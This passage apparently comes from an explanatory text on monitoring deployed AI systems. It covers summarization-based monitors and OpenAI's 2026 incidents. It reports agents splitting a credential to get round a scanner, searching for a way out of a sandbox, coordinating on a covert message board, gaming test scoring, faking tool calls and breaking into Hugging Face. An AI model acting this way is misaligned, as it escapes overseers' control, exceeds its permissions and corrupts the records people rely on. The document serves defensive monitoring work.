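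Clio looks for patterns across users, but one user's actions over time can also form a pattern. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes a monitor that works in two stages.

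In the first stage, a language model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. The original interaction may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. If each interaction has 100,000 tokens and each summary has 300, then 300 summaries total 90,000 tokens, fewer than a single original interaction.

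The report also grades the possible harm and cites typical interactions. Staff use the grade to decide which reports to read. If they agree that a report looks suspicious, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because the model might have cited only the interactions that support its conclusion.

Staff compared a set of first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. These rates are high enough to detect a click farm, because a few bad summaries among hundreds don't change the pattern. But if a user does one harmful thing and the summary omits it, the second stage can't detect it.

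The monitor caught some harms that its instructions didn't list, including attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues don't give a detection rate, so there may have been little serious abuse, or the monitor may have missed it.

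Per-user reports and Clio would catch different frauds at the shop. The reports would reveal one account that claimed 40 lost parcels but miss 40 accounts that claimed one each. Clio might find those 40 accounts if the descriptions it clusters mentioned a shared address.

### Sequences of actions

An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, raises the same problem within a single session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explained why the company had stopped relying on checks of individual actions. During limited internal use, one long-running model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because a command contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable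 alone, although the model's reasoning and its comments to the user explicitly described getting round the scanner.

A whole session can provide a monitor with much stronger evidence than any single action. Suppose a session contains 20 actions that are each 1.5 times as likely from an agent that is evading a rule as from one that isn't. No single action justifies an alarm. If the actions are independent evidence, all 20 together are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely from the evading agent. If one session in 10,000 involves evasion, the probability that this session does rises from 0.01% to about 25%. Actions in the same session are usually related, so the real increase would be smaller.

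OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This can be fast enough to prevent harm. In another incident, the model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment before it published results it had been told to post only internally. A monitor that detected the attempts would have had most of that hour to intervene.

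To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI gave no figures, and the model didn't always misbehave in the same way the second time. The company had built the monitor in response to these incidents, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour.

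### What single sessions showed in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that post on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that its own agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared server, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and their goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

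Much of this was visible in single sessions. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding the message board, and they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it already offers customers a monitor that reviews risky actions before they run, and that this monitor would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested. It calls these experiments preliminary.

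The behaviour wasn't rare either. If there were 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 4% of the total, and a random sample of 100 sessions would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would have been harder than collecting it, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

The record of actions was less reliable than the reasoning. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two examined different records. An operator who monitors only actions should use a log recorded somewhere the agent can't access.

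### What showed only across the agents

No single session showed how large or organised the effort was. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found nine agents whose assignments came, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. Each could see who had given it a task, but not necessarily who had started the chain. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. Any resulting failures would look ordinary in the test results, and only the board showed what other agents had learned from the experiments.

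Comparing misbehaviour across tasks might also have shown staff early on that impossible tasks were driving it. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set. Each of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents was misleading, because it had stayed roughly flat while more serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

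### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI lists several occasions on which staff or monitoring tools picked up part of the problem:

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the server to communicate |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to the hacking test and the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
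| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the shared server, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The last alert came six days too late to prevent the break-in, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. In terms of the condition s + r < d, the sign appeared early enough but the response failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Even after the crash, the incident managers didn't know how significant the message board was.

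Total traffic on a server is a very crude summary, but it still led responders to the agents' takeover. It did so only after the traffic had grown large enough to cause the crash.

At the time, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in its internal coding work, not in research tests like this one. It now claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR didn't check this claim because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, but it would be less reassuring for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity addresses a failure to act more directly than a better detector would.

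### Cost and privacy

Summaries make it affordable to cover every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so the shop's ten million would cost about $4,900. METR spent roughly $400,000 on computing to examine about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or around $300 per transcript. Those transcripts were far longer and METR was asking much harder questions, but nobody could examine every session of a large deployment at that price.

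Summaries can also protect users' privacy, because analysts can study general patterns without reading anybody's conversation. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Clio's final output included no clusters with private information. But Clio can't offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what the output can reveal about any one person. Such limits are hard to apply to the free text that Clio produces.

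Stopping abuse requires removing much of this protection, because a company can't block an account that its monitoring has made anonymous. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to their summaries as to the original conversations.

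### Keeping the raw records

Deleting the conversations and keeping only the summaries would save storage and protect users further, but the operator could then analyse only what the summaries' designer had chosen to record. If the shop keeps only daily flag counts by topic, and later learns that fraudsters share delivery addresses, it can't count flags by address. OpenAI could discover the rise in serious communication during training only because it still had the original records and could search them for behaviour it had learned about in July.

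Investigators also need the originals to check the summaries. METR's three investigators couldn't read 1,300 enormous transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and further layers of summary would have repeated the error.

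METR also used the raw records to test its own coverage. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

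The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the intervening period contained no other critical steps.

An operator can limit the privacy cost by restricting access to the raw records and deleting them after a fixed time. The records have to be kept for longer than a problem is likely to go unnoticed. The first message on the agents' original board dates from 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. Under a 30-day limit, all records from before 20 June would have been deleted by then.
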